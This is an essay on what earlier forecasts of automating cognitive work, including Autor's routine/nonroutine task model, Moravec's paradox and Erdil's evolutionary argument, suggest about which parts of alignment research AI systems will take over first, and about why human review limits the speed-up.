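# What earlier predictions about automating cognitive work teach about forecasting automated alignment research

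## What is being forecast, and the terms it needs

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked towards it, and their plans depend on a forecast of which parts of the research AI will take over early and which late. Economists, roboticists and AI researchers spent decades making similar forecasts about other mental work, ranking occupations and tasks by how soon computers would be able to do them. Enough time has now passed to see how accurate those forecasts were.

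In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. Writers and authors got 3.8% and developers of application software 4.2%. Computer programmers, whom the official classification lists separately, got 48%, which suggests that the estimates depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of a job. Thirteen years later, Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that its AI system Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Montoro added that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

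Frey and Osborne scored occupations, while Anthropic counted code, so Anthropic's figure doesn't refute theirs. A company could get nearly all its code from a machine and still employ as many developers as before. We can't judge whether the 4.2% was a good forecast until we settle what it was a forecast of.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work that produces a result, such as a training script, a corrected fault or a paragraph of a contract. A job is a set of tasks.

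In an invented example, a programmer works forty hours a week: sixteen writing code, eight finding faults, six reading colleagues' code before it goes live, five in meetings and five working out what to build. If an AI system did all the writing instantly, it would automate the largest task but not the whole job. Twenty-four hours of work would remain, so the programmer could get through the old week's output at most 40/24, or about 1.7, times as fast. The general formula is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a fraction p of the work drops to zero time, the whole speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). In this example, p is 0.4.

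The bound assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice the mix changes. When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for more of it, and somebody has to read it all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses AI in its own development work, reports that its engineers now largely direct and review, that one employee had gone about five months without writing any code, and that human review has become a bottleneck. Jobs also gain new tasks. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week on something that hardly existed two years earlier.

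"AI will automate programming" can therefore be true of the sixteen hours but false of the job, and forecasters who don't specify which they mean can claim success either way. Tasks are a more useful unit than jobs for forecasting the automation of research, because a laboratory that wants to know what it can hand to a machine next year learns little from the odds that the job of "alignment researcher" will disappear.

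### Automated, feasible, and ranking rules

A task counts as automated when an AI system completes it to the standard of a competent professional without a person doing part of it. The last condition does a lot of work. If an engineer has to step in halfway and put the machine back on course, the machine has helped with the task and has not automated it, even if it typed every line. A share of code therefore says less than it seems to. Closer to the definition is another measure that Anthropic uses, which counts a coding session as a success only if the system clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. (A copy of Claude does the judging, which is a weakness of its own.)

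A task is feasible when a well-resourced laboratory could automate it, whether or not anyone has put the system to use. Frey and Osborne studied feasibility in this sense. They asked which engineering problems kept machines from doing an occupation, and acknowledged that they could not capture everything else that affects a decision to automate. Their history of technology shows that feasibility and use can differ widely. William Lee invented a stocking-knitting machine in 1589, but Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared for the hand-knitters' living. Machine knitting was feasible from that year on, regardless of how many hand-knitters were still employed. The gap between feasibility and use is probably much narrower in alignment research, because the laboratories that build the AI systems also employ many of the researchers and badly want the help.

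A ranking rule orders tasks by how soon they are expected to be automated, before there is direct evidence on each task. Forecasters would call it a prior. Career ladders suggest one such rule. By Anthropic's own description, a new employee there gets a fully specified task, such as fixing a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Someone who expects machines to progress in the same order would predict that junior work will be automated early and senior work late.

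The rule sounds sensible for software, but applied to a hospital it would have wrongly predicted that machines would turn patients in their beds before they read X-rays. A ranking rule can be persuasive in the setting that inspired it and fail badly in another, so the only way to find out how well it predicts is to test it on cases where the outcome is known. It also gives only the order in which tasks will be automated, not the dates, so someone could rank ten tasks correctly and still be fifteen years off on all of them.

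### What "before language models" means

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its makers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and tune them on an enormous body of writing until the program's predictions fit. They do not write rules of grammar, law or programming into it. Predicting text lets the program do many different tasks, because the likely continuation of a question is an answer, and the likely continuation of a comment describing a function is the code for that function.

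Programs of this kind existed for decades, mostly as parts of speech recognisers and translation software, and nobody would have asked one to do a professional's work. That changed between 2020 and 2022. In mid-2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Given a few examples of a task in ordinary text, it could often do the task without having been trained for it specifically. It translated, summarised and wrote short pieces of working code, with many mistakes. Coding assistants built on its successors followed in 2021. Developers then trained such models further on people's ratings of their answers, which made them much better at following instructions. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made one of these models available to the general public.

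A ranking counts as made before language models if it appeared before mid-2020. Its makers had no system they could test on a paragraph or a programming problem, so they had to reason about writing and programming from general principles. Forecasts made between mid-2020 and the end of 2022 fall in an awkward middle period, when specialists had seen what language models could do but most other people had not. Since then, the main change has been from chatbots to agents, which are language models connected to tools. An agent can run the code it writes, look at the result and try again, sometimes for hours, without a person stepping in.

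### Alignment research and the plan to automate it

Much of alignment research looks like any other work with computers. One researcher might run an experiment, deliberately training a model to misbehave and then testing whether the laboratory's detection methods catch the fault. Another might measure how often a model agrees with a user's wrong answer because the user seems attached to it. A third might work on an argument about whether detection methods that caught every deliberately trained fault would also catch a model that went wrong in a way nobody planned and was cleverer than the people checking it. No test on today's models settles that question, and a laboratory may have to answer it before it can responsibly release a system.

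In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which rests on experiments and their results, from conceptual alignment research, which has to rely on people thinking it through. A single project can involve both. For example, counting flattering answers is empirical, while deciding which answers are flattering is at least partly conceptual.

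The idea of giving this work to machines traces fairly clearly to 2022, when Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment, using the start-up term for the smallest thing worth building. Leike argued that people could aim for an AI system capable enough to speed up alignment research and aligned well enough to be trusted with it, then use that system to help align more capable ones. They would not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The proposal relies on the hope that people can recognise good research more easily than they can produce it.

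A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) turned the proposal into a programme. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They set a four-year deadline of July 2027, and OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the announcement. To get an automated researcher they could trust, they planned to give people AI help in judging work that is too hard to judge unaided, automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model, and test the whole procedure on models they had misaligned on purpose. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Leike went to Anthropic, where his team took up the same aim.

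Carlsmith gives the best argument for building an automated alignment researcher before an aligned superintelligence. His version of the minimal system is more demanding than Leike's because it must safely do all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He reasons that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research system, and would then have fast expert help with the remaining work. It may also be that people can build only the research system unaided, in which case they would need its help to build an aligned superintelligence.

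The obvious objection to automating alignment research is that it is circular, since one needs an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* sets out the usual reply at length, which is to bootstrap. Today's imperfect methods align a weak assistant, the assistant helps improve the methods, and the improved methods align a stronger assistant. This works only if the research system is easier to align than a superintelligence. If it is just as hard, the laboratory has two unsolved problems instead of one. The reply also rests on the assumption that a system weak enough to be safe can do useful research, and whether it can depends on which tasks such a system masters early.

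### Why the order matters

The tasks automated last limit how much the plan can deliver. Leike has spoken of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies Amdahl's law to the low end of that range. A thousand years is 52,000 weeks, so machines would have to take over about 99.998% of the work to reach the required 52,000-fold speed-up. In a more modest case from the same essay, the AI writes whole papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human researcher spends one hour judging each. The hour of judging limits the speed-up to a factor of 100. Automating the easy nine-tenths of a field gives a factor of ten at best, and any larger speed-up requires automating some of the harder tasks that remain.

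The ranking should also influence what people do now. If agents will soon run most experiments, a laboratory might postpone some of its experiments and move its people to questions that machines will take longer to handle. A student choosing a specialism faces the same choice with more at stake. If machines were going to handle arguments before experiments, the opposite advice would apply. Carlsmith's strategy also assumes an order. He wants to automate empirical alignment research first, because people can check it better, and then use the automated labour to develop and test ways of checking conceptual research. The strategy would face a serious problem if conceptual work were needed at the start, for instance to decide which experiments are meaningful.

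A laboratory can prudently delegate a task only if it can tell good results from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes having a minimal research system from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and sound. A laboratory could have such a system for years and keep people supervising it. To plan that supervision, it needs to know for which tasks machines will produce professional-looking work before anyone can reliably judge it.

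Alignment research is also in a race with the rest of AI research. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and one in which AI speeds up the work of handling it safely. He most fears the case where the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* illustrates why speeding up alignment research is not enough by itself. Suppose that solving alignment and building an AI of general human ability would each take ten years. If automation cuts the alignment work to one year and leaves the other at ten, alignment is solved nine years before that AI is built. If it cuts both to one year, the world is probably worse off than before, because governments and regulators lose nine years of preparation. Both kinds of research consist largely of writing code,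 training models and reading graphs, so automating those tasks will tend to speed up both. Whether alignment research keeps pace then depends heavily on the tasks the two do not share, and on how long those take to automate.

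## The economists' ranking: work that follows rules and work that does not

The best-known ranking rule in economics began as an explanation of wages. By the late 1990s economists had found that industries that bought computers also tended to hire more college graduates. They called this pattern skill-biased technical change, but the term didn't explain why computers would make graduates more valuable. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for the reason by treating work as a collection of tasks and asking which of them a computer could perform.

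### Routine and nonroutine tasks

Autor and colleagues started from the Jacquard loom of 1801, arguably the first digital computer. The loom wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards, and a silk portrait of Jacquard took more than 10,000 of them. They argued that modern computers are like the loom in two ways: they follow stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency, and they work on symbols, such as numbers or holes in a card. Computing had become more than a trillion times cheaper, but people still had to write the instructions.

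A task is routine "if it can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed ...". Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much of a bookkeeper's calculating. A task is nonroutine when nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as code. Here the economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they can't list the steps they follow, so a programmer can't code those steps. Autor later called this Polanyi's paradox.

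The distinction has little to do with difficulty or prestige. Working out a ship's latitude and longitude with standard navigation aids counts as routine, while cleaning an office does not. Autor and colleagues then divided tasks a second time, into cognitive and manual, and made a prediction for each of the four combinations:

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace much of the labour. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing people. Computers make the workers much more productive. |
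| **Manual** | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers neither replace nor help the workers much. |

This ranking is coarse because it has only two ranks. Machines take the routine tasks, and people keep the rest until someone writes down the rules for them. The table doesn't order the nonroutine tasks, so it can't be used to predict whether machines would write legal briefs before they drove trucks. A forecaster using it would have put research in the late group, since forming and testing hypotheses is a fair short description of what scientists do. Programming is not in the table, but *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) lists software engineering among the kinds of work that require judgement as well as rules.

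Two of the paper's footnotes make the boundary less firm than the table suggests. One cites the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine that can't find its way around a busy garage can still fit a windshield if every car stops in the same place. The other notes that cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work although they can't verify a signature or make polite conversation. So a task can be open to automation even if people can't state the rules for how they now do it, because a cruder version with rules they can state may be good enough for the customer.

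### Why cheaper computers help some workers and replace others

Autor and colleagues put the argument into a formula for what an economy produces:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is the routine work people do, C is the routine work computers do, and L_N is the nonroutine work people do. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily output depends on nonroutine work. C is added to L_R, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour. Routine and nonroutine work are multiplied together, so production needs both, and more of either raises the value of the other.

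Suppose a firm employs ten people to do routine work and ten to do nonroutine work, and β is one half, so output is the square root of the product of the two kinds of work. Output is then 10. One more unit of either kind of work would add about 0.5, which is what each worker earns in a competitive market. Suppose also that enough computing to do one person's routine work costs 0.5, so the firm has no reason to buy any.

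Now the price of computing falls to 0.25. The firm buys computers until one more unit of routine work adds only 0.25 to output. By then it has 40 units of routine work, four times as much as nonroutine work, with ten units from people and 30 from computers. Output doubles to 20. Routine workers now earn 0.25, because nobody will pay them more than a computer costs. Nonroutine workers' pay doubles to 1, because they have four times as much routine work to build on.

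Some of the routine workers will want to switch to nonroutine work. If five do, and are as good at it as the others, the firm has 15 nonroutine workers and needs 60 units of routine work. People do five of those units and computers do 55. People now do half as much routine work as before, even though the firm uses six times as much of it. Autor and colleagues give legal research as a real case of the same effect. Computers make a comprehensive search of the literature cheap, which improves the lawyer's argument.

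The model shows what happens to pay and employment once computers can do routine tasks and only routine tasks. The economists assume that limit rather than establish it, by putting C in the bracket with L_R and leaving it out of the other term. If machines could also stand in for L_N, cheap enough computing would cap the lawyer's pay as it caps the clerk's.

### What happened between 1960 and 1998

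To test the model, Autor and colleagues measured which tasks Americans did at work using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists chose a few of these ratings to represent their categories. The mathematics a job required stood for nonroutine analytic work, and responsibility for directing and planning stood for nonroutine work with people. The need to meet set limits, tolerances or standards stood for routine cognitive work, and finger dexterity stood for routine manual work. They converted each rating into a percentile of the 1960 workforce, so each measure averaged 50 in that year.

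Between 1970 and 1998, the average for nonroutine analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and the average for nonroutine work with people rose by 11.5. Routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, though both had grown in the 1960s, before computers were common in business. From the 1970s on, the shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Those industries had not differed significantly from the others in the 1960s.

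One of the tests is close to a backtest. The economists compared the share of each industry's work that was routine in 1960 with the industry's computer use in 1997. Industries with a routine share ten percentage points higher in 1960 were, on average, about 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997. The relationship is statistically strong, but routine work accounts for only about a tenth of the variation across the 140 industries, so it would have poorly predicted computer use in any single industry.

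Jobs also changed while keeping their names, so counting secretaries, for example, would not show how their work changed. In 1976 the Labor Department's handbook of occupations described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The paper's best-known number concerns employers' demand for college graduates, which had grown much faster than demand for other workers. The abstract says the model explains 60% of that shift between 1970 and 1998, but the body of the paper gives a range of 60 to 90% for only the last two decades of that period, and the range includes changes within occupations. For the whole period, the movement of workers between occupations that the paper could link to computers explains 20 to 25%. An earlier version, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological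 Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001), had put the share for 1970 to 1998 at 30 to 40%. Autor, Levy and Murnane call the calculation illustrative, partly because it treats computers as the cause of the changes in tasks when firms were deciding on both together. When they replaced their single ratings with blends of several, the decline in routine cognitive work was clearly tied to computers only in the 1990s.

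Even so, the ranking described its own period well. The broad movements matched the model's predictions, and the link to computers appeared when it should have. But the data could not show how long the boundary would last. Nearly every computer that businesses used in those years followed rules written by a programmer, so the statistics would have looked the same whether the limit applied to all computers or only to those that followed written rules.

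### How a present limit came to look permanent

In 2003, Autor and colleagues were careful to limit their claims to the present. They wrote that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity and general problem-solving "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". A footnote named the technology that would remove this constraint, software that recognises patterns, "e.g. neural networks". Such software was under development but had played little part in the computer revolution so far. Their example was speech recognition, which could pick out words and short phrases but could handle only rudimentary conversation. Today's language models are neural networks.

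Many later readers used the table but ignored the word "yet". Autor's 2014 essay on Polanyi's paradox probably encouraged this, although it discussed machine learning at length. A commentary published by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, cited Autor's work for the argument that people were likely to keep some advantages over machines "for the foreseeable future". Others were less sure that the boundary between routine and nonroutine work would last. Frey and Osborne had already changed the model in 2013 so that computers could do some nonroutine work.

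The paradox sounds more durable than the 2003 claim, and I think that explains much of the drift. Everyone expects computers to change, so "Today's computers need explicit instructions" is plainly a claim about the present. "We know more than we can tell" is about people, and will probably be just as true in fifty years. A forecast that appears to rest on human nature doesn't seem to need an expiry date. Four decades of data that fitted the table must have made it even easier to forget that the table described one kind of machine.

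Autor has since revised this view. *The labor market impacts of technological change* (Autor, 2022) divides forty years of economic thinking about computers and inequality into four stages. The model of routine and nonroutine tasks belongs to the second, and the fourth is an era of uncertainty about AI. By 2024, Autor was describing Polanyi's paradox as a past limit on "traditional computers", because before AI a programmer had to specify every step, branch and exception. AI picks up tacit knowledge by learning from examples.

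In the same essay, Autor describes AI's strengths as the exact inverse of older computers', saying that AI is good at judgement but untrustworthy with facts and numbers. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in early 2024, but it is a bad rule for ranking tasks. An agent that can write and run a program doesn't have to do its own arithmetic, so it can combine AI's strengths with those of older computers. Someone who reversed the 2003 table would have wrongly expected AI to be weak at exact, rule-bound work such as code.

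Autor was blunter in a later conversation with Yascha Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, where he said that AI "overcomes" the paradox. His examples of things people do without knowing the rules included making a persuasive argument and developing a hypothesis. The 2003 table had listed both among the tasks that computers would support rather than replace.

In *Expertise*, a more recent set of lecture slides, Autor and Thompson (2026) instead distinguish between the expert and inexpert parts of an occupation. If automation removes the inexpert parts, the remaining work is more specialised, so wages tend to rise and employment to fall. If it removes the expert parts, more people can do the job, so wages tend to fall and employment to rise. This theory describes what automation does to workers and offers little help in predicting which tasks will be automated first. In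 the model, machines start with the least expert of the tasks they can do and work upwards, much like the career-ladder rule, but that order is again an assumption.

The argument behind the 2003 ranking has two premises, that people cannot state the rules for many of the things they do and that a machine must be given the rules before it can do anything. The first has held up, since nobody has yet written down the rules for a good hypothesis or a persuasive brief. The second was a fair description of the computers in the 1960–98 data, but it stopped being true once machines could learn such tasks from examples. The prediction that research, legal writing and persuasion were among the tasks that would be automated late depended on this second premise.

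## Moravec's paradox as a ranking of tasks

The economists ranked tasks by whether a programmer could write them down, while roboticists reached a different ranking by watching their machines fail. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Other AI researchers had noticed the same thing, but the observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

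The field's history up to then fitted the paradox well. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a program solved hard logic problems in 1956 and another solved college calculus problems in 1961, but robots could not see and move well enough to stack children's blocks until the 1970s. Moravec reported in *Mobile Robots* (1984) that the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that a mainframe computer steered by television camera, stopped for 15 minutes to plan each metre of travel and needed about five hours to cross a large room.

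Moravec's explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving have been shaped by about a billion years of natural selection, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels easier than reasoning because people are so much better at it. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, illustrated the point with arithmetic. A person working out a sum uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform an early computer a millionfold. Early computers looked clever because people compared them with brains at arithmetic, one of the things brains do worst.

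Moravec also estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the skills the brain performs best. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and movements at a million points about ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly used computers that ran about a million instructions a second.

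### The order it gives

The same article turns the observation into an explicit ranking of tasks. Moravec imagined computing power as a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had reached the foothills by 1998, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

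Moravec's ranking and the economists' both have machines taking over arithmetic and record-keeping early and cleaning a building late, but they differ on reasoning. Autor and colleagues put forming hypotheses and medical diagnosis among the tasks people would keep, in the same late group as cleaning and driving. Moravec's landscape puts abstract reasoning only a little above arithmetic and far below physical work.

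In *The Language Instinct*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) predicted that the new generation of intelligent machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". Under the economists' table, both the analyst and the gardener would have been safe, so a case where one of them loses work to machines and the other doesn't would help to decide between the two rankings. The robots already working in car factories were an apparent exception to Pinker's prediction, but he explained that they could weld and spray-paint because neither task required them to see or hold anything.

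Receptionists differ from the other workers on Pinker's list because much of their work is talking to people, whereas a gardener needs eyes and hands. Pinker included them because he counted answering a question, along with recognising a face and lifting a pencil, among the abilities of a four-year-old that had turned out to be very hard to engineer.

### Language and common sense

Where language falls in the ranking depends on which version of the paradox one uses. If a skill's difficulty for machines depends on its age, language should fall in the middle, since it is much younger than walking and much older than algebra. If difficulty depends on how effortless the skill feels, conversation belongs with walking, because small children manage both without lessons. Both versions rank chess as easy for machines and catching a ball as hard, so for decades people had little reason to distinguish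 them.

Most of those who used the paradox ranked tasks by how effortless they are for people. Moravec himself placed social interaction among the hardest tasks to automate, and in 1984 he had listed common-sense reasoning among the "most vexing unsolved problems" in AI. Pinker suggested stumping a computer by asking whether zebras wear underwear, or whether Susan's head goes with her when she goes to the store. Progress on such questions was slow for a long time. Davis and Marcus called it "frustratingly slow" in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. Gunning (2018) still described general common-sense reasoning as elusive in *Machine Common Sense*, a concept paper for the US defence research agency DARPA.

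In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with walking down a crowded sidewalk. She considered complex mathematical problems, Go and translation between hundreds of languages relatively easy. The timing was unlucky for her claim about conversation, since she was writing in mid-2021, a year after GPT-3 and less than a year and a half before ChatGPT. She also put conversation and translation in different categories, but they turned out to be closely related, since a language model does both by continuing a text.

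Common sense was hard for the programs of the time largely because people had to write the facts in by hand. Nobody can list everything a child knows about zebras, heads and floors, so a program built this way will always have gaps. The billion years of evolution behind that knowledge don't make it any harder to learn from an enormous body of text, where people mention most of it in passing. The paradox therefore shared the second premise of the economists' argument, that a machine must be given the rules, even though its stated explanation was biological.

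Moravec's own forecast was more careful than the slogan. In his 2000 article he expected four generations of general-purpose robots, with computing power comparable to that of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. The first would follow fixed programs, the second would learn from reward, and the third would rehearse actions in a simulated world. Only the fourth could abstract and generalise. He wrote that existing reasoning programs already did well in very narrow fields, but that a medical diagnosis program still needed a practitioner to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He put narrow reasoning early and general reasoning last, after the perception that would give its symbols meaning. People who cite him for the view that machines will do science before they fold laundry leave out the part of his ranking that puts general reasoning last.

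### Erdil's version: evolution tuned the way brains learn

A skill's evolutionary age cannot fully explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. Ege Erdil raised this objection in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Erdil revised the evolutionary argument to meet the objection and called the result speculative.

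Erdil first compares how much information the brain and the genome can store. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths store what a person has learned. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, although two bits per pair gives about 750. Either way, the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much, so the genome cannot contain a list of learned connections. It has room only for a general layout, a method of learning and some basic instincts. Moravec had noticed the same mismatch in 1998 and contrasted it with insects, whose genomes are large enough to specify the wiring of their much smaller nervous systems.

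If the connections don't come from the genome, the brain has to learn them during a lifetime. Erdil therefore asks how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation, so the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. (The lower figure matches Moravec's estimate from the retina.) Thirty years is about a billion seconds, which gives:

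(10^14 to 10^16 operations per second) × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 operations

Erdil estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least this much computation, and far more data than any person takes in. If they had also learned as efficiently as a brain, they would have been superhuman, so the brain must have better learning methods, at least for some skills.

Natural selection would have tuned people most for tasks that their ancestors had performed for a long time and where better performance meant more surviving offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is also old, but being good at it helps an animal little if its companions are not. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have improved it much. Erdil concludes that machines will master a task early if evolution did little to tune people for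 it and developers can train a system on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

The argument assumes that evolution could still make improvements after the first few million years. Erdil supports this by pointing to AI systems' poor performance at some tasks, which he admits isn't decisive. Relying on this evidence also makes the argument nearly circular, since the theory is meant to predict that machines will perform poorly on old skills.

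### The gap between the median and the best

No one can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for skill at a task such as bookkeeping, so Erdil proposes using the variation in skill among people as a proxy. Strong selection leaves little variation. Genetic differences don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects machines to master a task early if the best people are far better at it than the median person after the same amount of training. This also explains why the paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far experts are ahead of them, so they think chess is harder than speaking, and speaking harder than controlling one's muscles.

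Erdil derived four predictions about what AI would automate, at least partly, before most other work:

- The abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research. The obstacle is a lack of good training data, which he expected developers to overcome by paying experts and generating data artificially.
- Software engineering, where there is plenty of public code to learn from.
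- Art that needs no physical skill and no human artist, such as novels, music and digital images.
- Large parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected people to keep the posts, for social and legal reasons, and to become much more productive in them.

He predicted that car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated late because their work requires dexterity. In his view, working in person isn't enough to protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists also work in person but don't need much dexterity.

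Erdil's predictions about software and mathematics have held up well, but he made them in December 2024, when programmers already used AI assistants every day. They are therefore weaker evidence for his method than the same predictions made in 2014 would have been.

The proxy also has problems. When Erdil's essay appeared on a forum, one reader objected that walking and talking seem easy only because nobody remembers the years spent learning them, and that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however long they trained. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an old skill and that running is a fairer test. The best marathon runners finish in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would not beat a champion.

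The reply compares a ratio of finishing times with the chance of winning a game. We have no common unit for comparing how much people vary at chess and at running, or at writing novels and at plumbing, so ranking tasks by this proxy takes a good deal of judgement about how to measure each one. Wide gaps in performance also have other causes, such as unequal schooling or luck.

### Narayanan's critique: which tasks get counted

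In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, that the paradox was neither true nor useful. He pointed out that nobody had ever tested it. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot one rating against the other, but choosing the sample is difficult.

Many tasks are easy for both people and machines. A child can play tic-tac-toe and judge how bright a picture is, and so can a simple program. Programmers solve thousands of such problems without anyone writing a paper about them. Other tasks are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered ancient script. AI researchers mostly leave these alone because there is so little progress to report. They pay attention to tasks like playing soccer, which is easy for people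 and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is easy for machines and nearly impossible for people.

A hypothetical example shows how much this selection matters. Suppose someone rates 100 tasks as easy or hard, for people and for machines, and 25 tasks fall into each of the four combinations. The correlation between the two ratings is 0, so knowing that people find a task hard doesn't help predict whether machines will. If the rater then drops the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and the correlation is −1. The paradox now appears to hold for every task, although none of the ratings have changed.

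A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes much the same argument but draws the more generous conclusion that Moravec gave people good reason to stop assuming tasks easy for them will be easy for a machine. It argues that the popular slogan goes too far in treating human and machine difficulty as opposites, when they may have little to do with each other.

Narayanan's other main objection is to the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs Moravec admired, such as the 1970s block-moving planner STRIPS, worked in closed domains, where someone can specify all the rules in advance, as in chess. Law and scientific research are open domains, where reasoning depends on common sense. The paradox's followers consider common sense hard for machines, so they can't consistently call reasoning in these domains easy. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning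 may not be a separate skill, and that it relies on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years.

### What each side can answer

Erdil's version avoids much of the selection problem because it doesn't depend on human and machine difficulty being opposites. He starts from the claim that the two are at best weakly related, and ranks tasks by evolutionary history and training data. But tasks that are hard for both humans and machines still cause trouble for his proxy. If a few talent scouts are much better than the rest at spotting hits, the proxy implies that this task will be automated early, yet it is one of Narayanan's examples of a problem on which AI has made essentially no progress. Erdil would probably answer that the data are poor, but then the data condition would explain the lack of progress, rather than evolutionary history.

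The inconsistency about common sense is harder to attribute to Moravec, who put general reasoning last for roughly the reason Narayanan gives. The criticism does apply to the many people who turned his observation into a forecast about scientists.

Narayanan offers computer vision as a counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until performance at recognising objects jumped around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind the jump dated from the 1980s, but only became practical once graphics processors were fast enough. Moravec has a good reply, since he had said all along that machines would be able to see once they had enough computing power. But his ranking still has a problem, because machines could recognise objects in photographs years before they could do original mathematics, except in narrow cases like the theorem in algebra that a program proved in 1996 after mathematicians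 had failed for sixty years. Theorem proving looked nearly automated in 1998, but much harder mathematics remained.

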